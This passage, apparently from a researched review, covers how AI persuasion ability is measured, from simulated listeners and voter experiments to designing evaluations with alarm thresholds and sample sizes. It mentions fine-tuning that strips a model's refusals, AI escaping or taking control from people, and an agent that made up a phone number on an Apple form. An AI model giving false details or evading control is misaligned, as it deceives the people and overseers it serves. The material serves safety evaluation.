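METR avoids some of these choices by using human working time as its scale. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it recorded how long skilled professionals took over each task, then found the length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. This scale extends well beyond short exam questions, but it also has an upper limit, because a task that nobody finishes has no human time. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

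For decisions about safety, it is usually most useful to compare a model with the people someone would otherwise hire. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues, for example, that AI in courts should be compared with senior lawyers and judges rather than paid survey respondents. A comparison with world champions instead tests whether the model can do something no person can.

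### AI judges and simulated listeners

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators use a language model as the listener. They give the model a description of a person and an argument, and it predicts whether the argument would change that person's mind. If this worked, an evaluator could test thousands of arguments in an afternoon.

The best evidence for simulating survey participants with language models concerns average effects. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study of 70 survey experiments in which effects estimated with GPT-4 correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. GPT-4 predicted the results at least as well as human forecasters. But a high correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration. The correlation would be 1 even if every simulated effect were twice the real one.

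Simulations of people often exaggerate human responses. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), simulated voters were easier to persuade than human participants, although their responses followed a similar pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews a large replication project in which up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people became significant in simulation, depending on the model.

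In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed 179 Republicans headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, some of which an AI had rewritten in milder words. The rewriting had no effect on how much the readers trusted the headlines, but it had robust effects on conservatives simulated by each of the six AI models tested. A deeper rewrite did affect people, and the simulations generally got the direction right but overestimated some of the effects.

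Simulated listeners do worse still at judging individual arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

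Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched the real outcome about 59% of the time, a kappa of 0.18. The worst matched it 54% of the time, a kappa of 0.08. Some of this failure is unavoidable, because whether a reply changes one person's mind depends on much that isn't in the text.

However, the models made systematic mistakes. They preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, although people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. An evaluator who used the models to choose between persuaders could reward the wrong skill. Adding more models wouldn't help much, since they agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

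In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading three Reddit comments on each, and had six models simulate every participant. When given people's real starting views, five of the models had no detectable overall bias in either direction, but their typical error for an individual was 0.6 to 0.8 steps on a five-step scale. These models changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

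The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). The participants disagreed a good deal with each other, so there was no single ranking to predict. All six models failed when they also had to guess the starting views. They put too few people at the extremes, which also changes how far the simulated listeners' views can shift.

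Evaluators can get very different results from the same simulation method. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers depend on the model, the description of the person, the wording, the order of the options and the response format. Even three choices for each of these five would give 243 versions of an experiment. An evaluator could try several and report the one that gave the expected answer, perhaps without intending to mislead anyone. AI judges have similar weaknesses. The study of AI in courts found that its judge models changed their decisions when the parties or arguments appeared in a different order.

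A simulated listener can still be useful if it learns from real reactions, as the reward model for Llama-3.1-8B did. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes another approach, a program that keeps an explicit record of the simulated person's beliefs. The program breaks each message into separate points, updates the beliefs and then writes a reply.

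Simulations like these could help evaluators narrow a long list of prompts before testing the best few on people. The simulations are least trustworthy for a model far above the human level, because no one has yet recorded how people react to arguments that good.

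## When one skill is enough to cause harm

A model can be better than anyone at persuading people and still be unable to do much harm, because most serious harms take several steps. To steal a large sum from a company, for example, someone has to find out who approves payments, open an account to receive the money, talk an employee into making the transfer, move the money on before the bank freezes it, and avoid leaving a trail. A model that is brilliant at talking to employees and poor at everything else will almost certainly fail at one of these steps. This is the best argument that isolated skills are less dangerous than they look, and it gets stronger as the number of steps grows.

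### A plan with five steps

If every step is essential and the steps are independent, the chance that a plan succeeds is the product of the chances for each step:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

A model with a 0.99 chance at the persuasion step and a 0.1 chance at each of the other four succeeds 0.99 × 0.1⁴ of the time, or about once in 10,000 tries. More training in persuasion would be nearly useless, because even a perfect persuader would succeed about once in 10,000 tries. Doubling the model's chance at any one weak step would double its overall chance of success.

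However, a person can handle the other four steps. If they have a 0.8 chance of success at each, the plan succeeds 0.99 × 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41%. Other software can also supply the missing skills, as when a general model does the planning for a biological design tool.

How much the model adds depends on what the person could have done without it. Someone with a 0.1 chance at the persuasion step would succeed about 4% of the time alone and 41% of the time with the model. Someone with a 0.8 chance at that step would already succeed 33% of the time alone. A competent model, with a 0.8 chance at persuasion, would also raise the first person's chance to 33%. In a plan like this, an isolated skill is most dangerous when the person using the model lacks that skill, and it need not be superhuman.

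The steps of a real plan are rarely independent, partly because a careless target makes every step easier. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and the model working alone has a 19% chance of succeeding at each weak step against a careless company and a 1% chance against a careful one. The average is still 10% per step, but the whole plan now succeeds about once in 1,550 tries.

The formula also leaves out repeated attempts. If the model could try each weak step ten times without consequences, its chance of succeeding at each would rise from 10% to 65%, and its chance of completing the plan would be about 18%. But failures can alert people. If the model has to restart the plan after each failure, and each failure has a 1% chance of leading the police to shut the operation down, the model has only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding.

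Working together can also fail, because the person has to understand what the model produced and use it correctly. If they manage this only half the time, the 41% falls to about 20%.

Persuasion is unusual among skills because a model can use it to get help with what it can't do itself. If one person in 100 would agree to help, a model that talks to 300 people has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the model might not need any tricks, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. Binder compares this to a market maker in finance, who profits by enabling trades that both sides want. But Binder has very intelligent models in mind, since spotting such opportunities takes wide knowledge of people and their circumstances, and a narrow model might have to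 offer money or lie instead.

### Accidents and dependence on people

Morris and colleagues give reasons why uneven ability might make a model more dangerous and reasons why it might make it safer. A model with superhuman ability in a narrow domain may lack the common sense to use it safely, which they call the "Golem Problem". It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. One of their hypothetical models is very persuasive but bad at getting facts right, so it could convince many people of something false even if nobody intended it to.

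On the other hand, a specialist model can't carry out a complicated plan across several domains alone. It needs people to fill its gaps, so they would probably supervise it more closely. Morris and colleagues think this arguably makes a jagged model less likely to escape human control than an evenly capable one. They also expect models with very low general ability to have little effect on society, whatever their strengths, because having an effect probably requires some minimum of memory or planning. They call for research on how uneven ability relates to actual risks.

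A model's need for human help is a good safeguard against it causing harm on its own, provided the people helping would object to what it was doing. But this doesn't protect against a person who wants to cause harm and lacks only the one skill the model has. It may not prevent accidents either, because people who see a model do one thing brilliantly may trust it with things it does badly.

The persuasion experiments show how much of the work people can do for a model. Researchers recruited the participants, chose the issues and started every conversation, so the small Llama model that matched GPT-4o did not have to plan a campaign or find an audience.

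### Voters in three countries

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems already out-persuade experts in typed conversations and laboratory fundraising. The remaining question is what this skill achieves in the world. The experiment closest to a real campaign is *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which Lin, Rand and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. As Waldron (2026) describes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the researchers randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions. The American conversations had three rounds of messages and, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, took about six minutes.

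| Vote | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters | About 1 in 25 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 among opponents | About 1 in 10 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 among opponents | About 1 in 10 |
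| Massachusetts ballot on legalising psychedelics | About 500 | More than 10 at its largest | – |

The last column comes from News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, which quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study. The differences between rows suggest chatbots have more influence where people hold weaker opinions. Most Americans already had an opinion of Donald Trump, but few had probably thought much about psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* adds that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

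The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering facts, as in other experiments, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

The 3.9-point shift in the United States was about four times as large as the effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, though Rand called the American results "not a huge effect." *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai also caution that real voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages, whereas the participants had agreed to take part and knew they were talking to an AI.

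A direct comparison with advertisements was less favourable to AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it argued for an immigration policy, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watch an unrelated video as a control. The chatbot and the teacher's video had almost the same effect, both immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

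The prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues based their prompts on training materials for human canvassers and told the models to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport. Similar prompts did poorly in the 2025 study of 19 models, so the comparison might have favoured AI if the chatbots had concentrated on evidence.

### Getting people to talk

A chatbot can't persuade anyone who won't talk to it, and Rand describes this as a high bar to clear. For a campaign, the arithmetic is:

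people persuaded = people reached × share who talk × effect per conversation

Chen and colleagues measured the middle term by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. One campaign offered $1 for a conversation, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (about 0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as their first experiment suggested, the campaign changes the mind of about one in 2,300 people who see the advertisement. A model twice as persuasive would change the mind of about one in 1,100. Even a model that convinced everyone it talked to would change the minds of at most about 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement.

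They also estimated what it would cost to win one voter:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertisement on YouTube | – | $100 |

These figures make AI look cheaper, but they depend on very unequal assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed 100% for the chatbots. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbots, and conclude that chatbots would be hard to use on a large scale,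 since Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes how campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections tried bots that imitated candidates and texted with thousands of voters at once. People in the texting industry disagreed about whether this would transform campaigning or just annoy voters. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every 1,000 targeted. This isn't a pure test of persuasion, because campaigns use such texting mainly to hear from more voters and only occasionally to persuade them, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports.

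Once people start talking to an AI, it may persuade them more easily than a person would. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Chen and colleagues found no such difference when their chatbot discussed immigration, perhaps because people defend their political opinions no matter who challenges them.

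All this evidence comes from campaigns and researchers who had to find an audience, but a company that runs a popular assistant already has one. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, told Science News that a chatbot could steer someone towards politics during a conversation about something else, such as dinner. Anyone who could secretly change how such an assistant behaves would not have to find an audience, which is the step that stops most campaigns.

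### Missing effects or hidden ones

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can persuade people cheaply, but calls this the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

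In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that AI's success at persuading people in experiments does not carry over to the real world. Participants sign up to read long messages, often don't hold strong opinions and tend to trust the AI, while a canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli adds that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed, but in key races the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

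The election results are weak evidence about persuasive skill. An AI-generated video is a cheaper kind of advertisement and has little in common with a conversation in which a model answers objections. Many other things influenced voters in 2026, and polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements.

Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. These operators were motivated and unscrupulous, so their failure suggests that good text alone doesn't attract an audience. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and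 clumsy ones are probably easier to catch.

Linch also gives real-world effects more weight than experiments. Linch's October estimate therefore puts AI below the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes winning attention. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle, so part of the disagreement about whether AI is "superhuman" at persuasion is about what "persuasion" means. This difference in definition matters little for judging harm, because a campaign needs both attention and good arguments.

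A reasonable objection to all three is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. The University of Zurich's AI accounts posted on a Reddit forum for months, and people kept crediting them with changing their minds. A similar operation might leave no public trace, especially if the operator ran the model on private computers.

The more likely effects are to be visible, the more seeing none should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody is already using AI persuasion effectively, and that if nobody were, there would be no signs of it 95% of the time. If effective use would be visible 90% of the time, seeing no signs should lower the person's estimate from 20% to about 3%. If it would be visible only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 16%.

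The objection is stronger for small operations than for large ones. A covert campaign could influence a few thousand people unnoticed, but a national shift of several points would be much harder to hide, even if nobody could identify the cause. Legal businesses also have little reason to hide success. A later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), observes that workers in industries that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. If models were already far better than professional salespeople at the whole job, sales firms would probably be adopting them as quickly as software companies have.

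Current evidence therefore favours Simon and Tadepalli's view of open, large-scale political persuasion, but it is much less informative about targeted or secret uses. It is also a poor guide to what better models could do. Linch thinks AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders in the broad sense, and that this ability would matter in many of the earliest ways an AI could take control from people.

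### What makes a single skill sufficient

A low success rate can be dangerous when attempts are cheap to repeat. Suppose a fraudster's model texts a million people, 1.7% reply, as in the midterm campaign, and 1% of those send money, making 170 victims. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation to run their model, so the 17,000 conversations would cost about $850. A political campaign with the same reply rate and a 5-point effect per conversation would gain 850 votes from a million texts. Those votes would matter only if the election were extremely close, whereas the fraudster profits from each victim.

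Repetition can also improve the skill. Kokotajlo argues that some persuasion strategies work only after they have been refined extensively for a particular kind of target. No human persuader has enough conversations to learn from, but an AI with records of millions might. There is little sign of this so far, since tailoring arguments to individuals helped very little in the 2025 experiments.

A single skill can also do more harm when the victim takes the necessary action. In the theft from a company, the employee already has permission to make the payment, so the model doesn't need to be able to break into the bank's computers. Persuasion has this advantage over most other dangerous skills because it can get a voter to cast a vote or a customer to type in a password.

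Other skills need a willing human partner, so the risk depends on how many people could fill that role. Almost anyone could use a model to identify the author of an anonymous text. An employer, for example, only has to paste an anonymous complaint into a chatbot and can then dismiss the employee it names. A wrong answer may still cause harm, since the employer might dismiss someone who didn't write the complaint. Far fewer people could misuse a biological design model, because they would need uncommon laboratory skills and equipment. For most people who wanted to try, a 0.8 chance of success at each of the remaining steps would be unrealistically high.

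Slow defences give all these uses more time to work. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities could compromise power grids or banks before defenders were ready. A software company can fix a flaw once it knows about it, and a bank can block a known kind of transfer, but people's defences against persuasion change less predictably. The players who faced Cicero became good at spotting it, and Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people who know more about how AI works seem harder for it to persuade. But a developer can release a more persuasive model to everyone on the same day, faster than that knowledge can spread from person to person.

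## How to test for a single skill

A test for one dangerous skill starts with a description of how someone would use it to cause harm, because most later choices depend on that description. In an invented example, a group expects to lose a referendum by 20,000 votes. It downloads an open-weight model, prepares it to argue for its side, and pays for typed conversations with 200,000 voters on the other side. Each voter who switches narrows the gap by two votes, so the group needs 10,000 switches, or 5% of the people it talks to.

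For this plan, the evaluator needs to measure how often a typed conversation gets opponents of a policy to support it, and whether they still support it when they vote a few weeks later. A plan to defraud pensioners would need a different test, one that uses older participants and measures payments instead of opinions.

The definition has to be this specific because results from one setting carry over poorly to others. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments and least effective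 on health. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The experiments also measured actions. After giving their final opinion on a policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the investment version, they could stake a $1 bonus on the strategy they had just chosen. Google DeepMind (2026) uses these experiments as the basis for testing its models for harmful manipulation.

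### Preparing the strongest version of the model

The evaluator should adapt the model before testing it, as the group in the example would. Akbulut and colleagues changed only the model's instructions. They gave one version a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and gave another the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On policy topics, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions were usually about equally effective. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less. Telling a model to manipulate is therefore not a reliable way to make it persuasive, and counting manipulative phrases is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

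A capable misuser would more likely use the methods that worked in earlier experiments, prompting the model to concentrate on information and using a reward model to choose among its replies. How far the evaluator should go depends on the access users will have. Users can retrain an open-weight model however they like, but with a hosted model they can change only the prompts and whatever else the company's services allow.

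OpenAI set the closest precedent when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that tests of such a model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

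The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking version barely improved, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

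So extra training helped most where something specific was limiting the model. The same may be true of persuasion, since a reward model made a small model much more persuasive without improving its general ability. Wallace and colleagues did not test persuasion, but someone with the budget they assumed could easily afford the conversations needed to train such a reward model.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached the company's "High" threshold, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Part of the case for release was that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. That comparison is useful, but developers could use it to justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider the absolute level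 of risk too.

One objection to building the most dangerous version of a model is that it creates the hazard evaluators are worried about, since somebody could steal the model or copy the method. OpenAI kept its modified models private and published only a general description of the training. The AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the contest with experts, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effects could be used to train persuasive models.

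This objection is weakest when a developer is about to release a model's weights, since anyone with the budget could soon build the same thing. It is stronger for a skill that nobody has yet managed to train, because publishing a success would show others that it can be done. Evaluators can limit the hazard by working in stages. They can start with prompts, then add a reward model, and retrain the model itself only if the earlier results are inconclusive. They have no reason to build anything stronger once a result is clearly dangerous.

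### Participants and control groups

The right control group for the referendum depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with a chat about a neutral topic, which measures the total effect of the conversation. The evaluator needs this comparison to find out whether the group could win its 10,000 votes. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with cards that also argued for one side, which measures how much more a conversation persuades people than reading does. This comparison would show whether the group could do nearly as well with leaflets.

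A persuasive control can also make a model look weak. On the health topics, the control cards carried favourable and critical reviews from an invented focus group and were unusually effective. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the model's poor result on those topics.

The evaluator needs human persuaders only to find out whether the skill is superhuman, and they are the expensive part of the test. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour, so 600 participants in 20-minute sessions would cost about £2,400. Their professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so 975 conversations of 14 minutes each would cost about £32,000, excluding waiting time. The referendum plan would work just as well with a model that was no better than a good canvasser, so a test of that plan can leave the canvassers out.

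In tests on people, evaluators can't ethically cause the harm they are trying to predict. Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, investment funds and supplements, so nobody could lose savings or take a useless pill. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had been false, then had to take a quiz on it.

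Such an explanation is especially important if the model lies. In the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. Without a correction, people would leave believing false claims.

The results are probably too low because evaluators cannot responsibly let a model threaten people, exploit someone's loneliness for months or practise on children.

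### How many people to recruit

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest difference the evaluator needs to detect:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is that difference, and σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after adjusting for their starting ratings. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If σ is 20 points, detecting a difference of 4.6 points, the AI's lead over elite debaters, takes about 300 people per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 6,300 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

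A σ of 20 is slightly optimistic. The 95% interval for the AI's lead over the debaters is ±1.5 points, based on 1,030 conversations with debaters and more than 6,000 with AI, which implies a σ of about 23.

An 80% chance of detection may also be too low. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. For a 95% chance, replace 0.84 in the formula with 1.645.

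| σ | Chance of detection | People per group to detect 4.6 points | People per group to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 300 | 6,300 |
| 20 | 95% | 490 | 10,400 |
| 23 | 80% | 390 | 8,300 |
| 23 | 95% | 650 | 13,750 |

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their time and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human group, rather than using a calculation like this. With a σ of 23, two groups of 1,000 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.9 points.

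Lasting effects are smaller, so they take more people to detect. Months after the contest, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting an effect that size takes about 1,700 people per group. About 69% of participants answered the later survey, so the evaluator would have to start with about 2,500 per group.

The formula assumes that all conversations are independent, but 56 debaters held those 1,030 conversations. If one debater is unusually good, all of that person's conversations will tend to go well. The uncertainty in the group's average then has two parts:

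variance of the average = σ² / n + τ² / K

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of skill among persuaders is only 0.7 points. With about 18 conversations per persuader, that variation raises the number of conversations needed by about 2%. A standard deviation of 3 points would raise it by about 40%.

Holding more conversations reduces only the first part of the variance. With a τ of 3, the evaluator would need at least 71 persuaders for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, so 56 would be too few however many conversations each one held. A similar problem arises when the same listener takes part several times.

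### Setting the alarm level and repeating the test

Before collecting any data, evaluators should decide which result would count as an alarm and what they would do about it. Otherwise, a developer who wants to release a model can find a reason why the result isn't bad enough. In the referendum example, the alarm level is a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of opponents who switch sides.

A test with about 430 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. If 5% of the control group and 8% of those who talk to the model switch, the difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 6.3. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the interval includes the alarm level of 5 points. With 2,000 people per group and the same percentages, the interval would be 1.5 to 4.5, which rules out the alarm level.

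Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want safety claims to rest on equivalence tests, which check whether the data show that an effect lies within limits chosen in advance. A simple version is to treat the model as dangerous unless the whole interval lies below the alarm level. This gives developers a reason to run large tests, since a small test will rarely produce an interval narrow enough to pass.

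A lower alarm level can trigger more testing before the main one triggers safeguards. In the referendum example, a 2-point rise might lead to a larger test or a test of a stronger version of the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear below its main thresholds. The company still describes its main threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory.

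The result applies only to the version of the model tested. Evaluators should repeat the test after further post-training, when someone publishes a better prompt or reward model, or when the model gains speech output. Each round should include the same older model as a reference. If the older model's effect also changes between rounds, the change probably comes from the participants or the topics.

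Running a full test after every update would be slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose a forecast based on benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

The weights β come from past studies on people. Developers would then run new human studies as spot checks and whenever the forecast crossed a limit. This could work well for skills that rise with general ability but would be unreliable for isolated ones. Scores from a persuasion reward model would probably be better predictors than mathematics or coding scores.

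OpenAI prefers to monitor models after release. Monitoring can reveal campaigns that no laboratory test would predict, and a company that hosts its model needs it anyway. But testing as well need not be expensive. Paying 4,000 participants £4 each for the larger referendum test would cost only about £16,000. For an open-weight model, monitoring isn't a real alternative to testing, because developers lack meaningful ways to intervene after release, as Wallace and colleagues point out.

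### Broader proposals

Researchers have proposed several other methods, which would reveal different kinds of skill:

| Method | What it is best at revealing | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Skills that help a person, even if the model can do little alone | Dangers with no safe substitute task |
| Open-world evaluation | Success at long, messy tasks | Skills that are unsafe to try out in public |
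| Published capability profile | A listed skill far above the model's others | Skills that are not on the list |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Skills hidden by refusals or a lack of training | Domains the evaluators did not train for |
| Open-ended search | Unlisted skills that a model can test and score | Skills that appear only with real people |

In an uplift study, Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They divide the third result by the first:

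U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 5 means people did five times as well with the model. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. This is the best of the five methods for testing a biological design model or an AI that coaches a human persuader.

The ratio can mislead when people rarely succeed without help. A rise from 1% to 5% gives the same U as a rise from 20% to 100%. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But if people without the model succeed 5% of the time, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of recording no successes. For persuasion, a difference in points is also easier to interpret than a ratio. The coached debaters' effect was 9.7 points, so a U of 5 would require a shift of nearly 49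 points.

Uplift studies need a safe substitute for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept one that predicted performance on similar tasks well enough, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variance. That is a modest standard, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and most of the variance could come from something the substitute doesn't measure.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose giving an AI agent a long task in the real world and studying closely what it does. People may step in when something unrelated to the skill blocks the agent, such as a test that keeps out bots. In their trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days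 later. The agent needed avoidable help once, after it lost track of some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

The agent's logs showed behaviour that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form, and it found a way to check for replies that cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state which skill they are measuring, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, watch the agent as it works, rehearse beforehand and report the cost.

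A single failed trial shows very little, because it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%. Persuasion is also hard to test this way, because a fully realistic test would involve people who had not agreed to take part, as in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment. If the skill is dangerous, publishing the logs could show others how to use it.

Published capability profiles would let people outside the company see a peak. Besides lists of cognitive abilities and practical skills, Morris and colleagues suggest a profile based on what people actually use a model for. This could reveal a use nobody had predicted, but only after release. They also note that people and models normally have tools, so a model tested without them may have a different profile from the finished product.

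One objection even to a profile of listed skills is that the list has no end. An American catalogue has 232 work activities, and the European one has about 14,000 skills. At 600 participants per skill, testing the European list on people would require 8.4 million participants. But most of those skills have no plausible route to serious harm, and many of the rest lead to the same few outcomes, so an evaluator can test for those outcomes instead. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model gets people to hand over a password without knowing whether it uses charm, impersonation or a skill that has no name. A list of harmful outcomes is much shorter than a list of skills, but somebody still has to think of each outcome.

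Open-ended search is the only one of these methods designed to find skills that nobody has listed. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one AI model acts as a scientist and keeps inventing new tasks for another model, or for itself, then scores the answers automatically. Tests on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families revealed thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures. In large surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

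A search like this might find that a model can identify who wrote an anonymous paragraph, because a computer can check the answer. It would be much worse at finding unusual persuasive skill, since the scoring model would have to guess how people would react. The scoring model may also fail to recognise answers that are better than its own. The results are most useful as leads that evaluators can follow up with a targeted test.

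### Dividing a limited budget

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a simple mathematical model of what happens when tests are too thin. They place all dangers on one scale, here from 0 to 10, and let r(u) stand for how sensitive the tests are at level u. If a model has reached level y and the alarm threshold is y*, then:

chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

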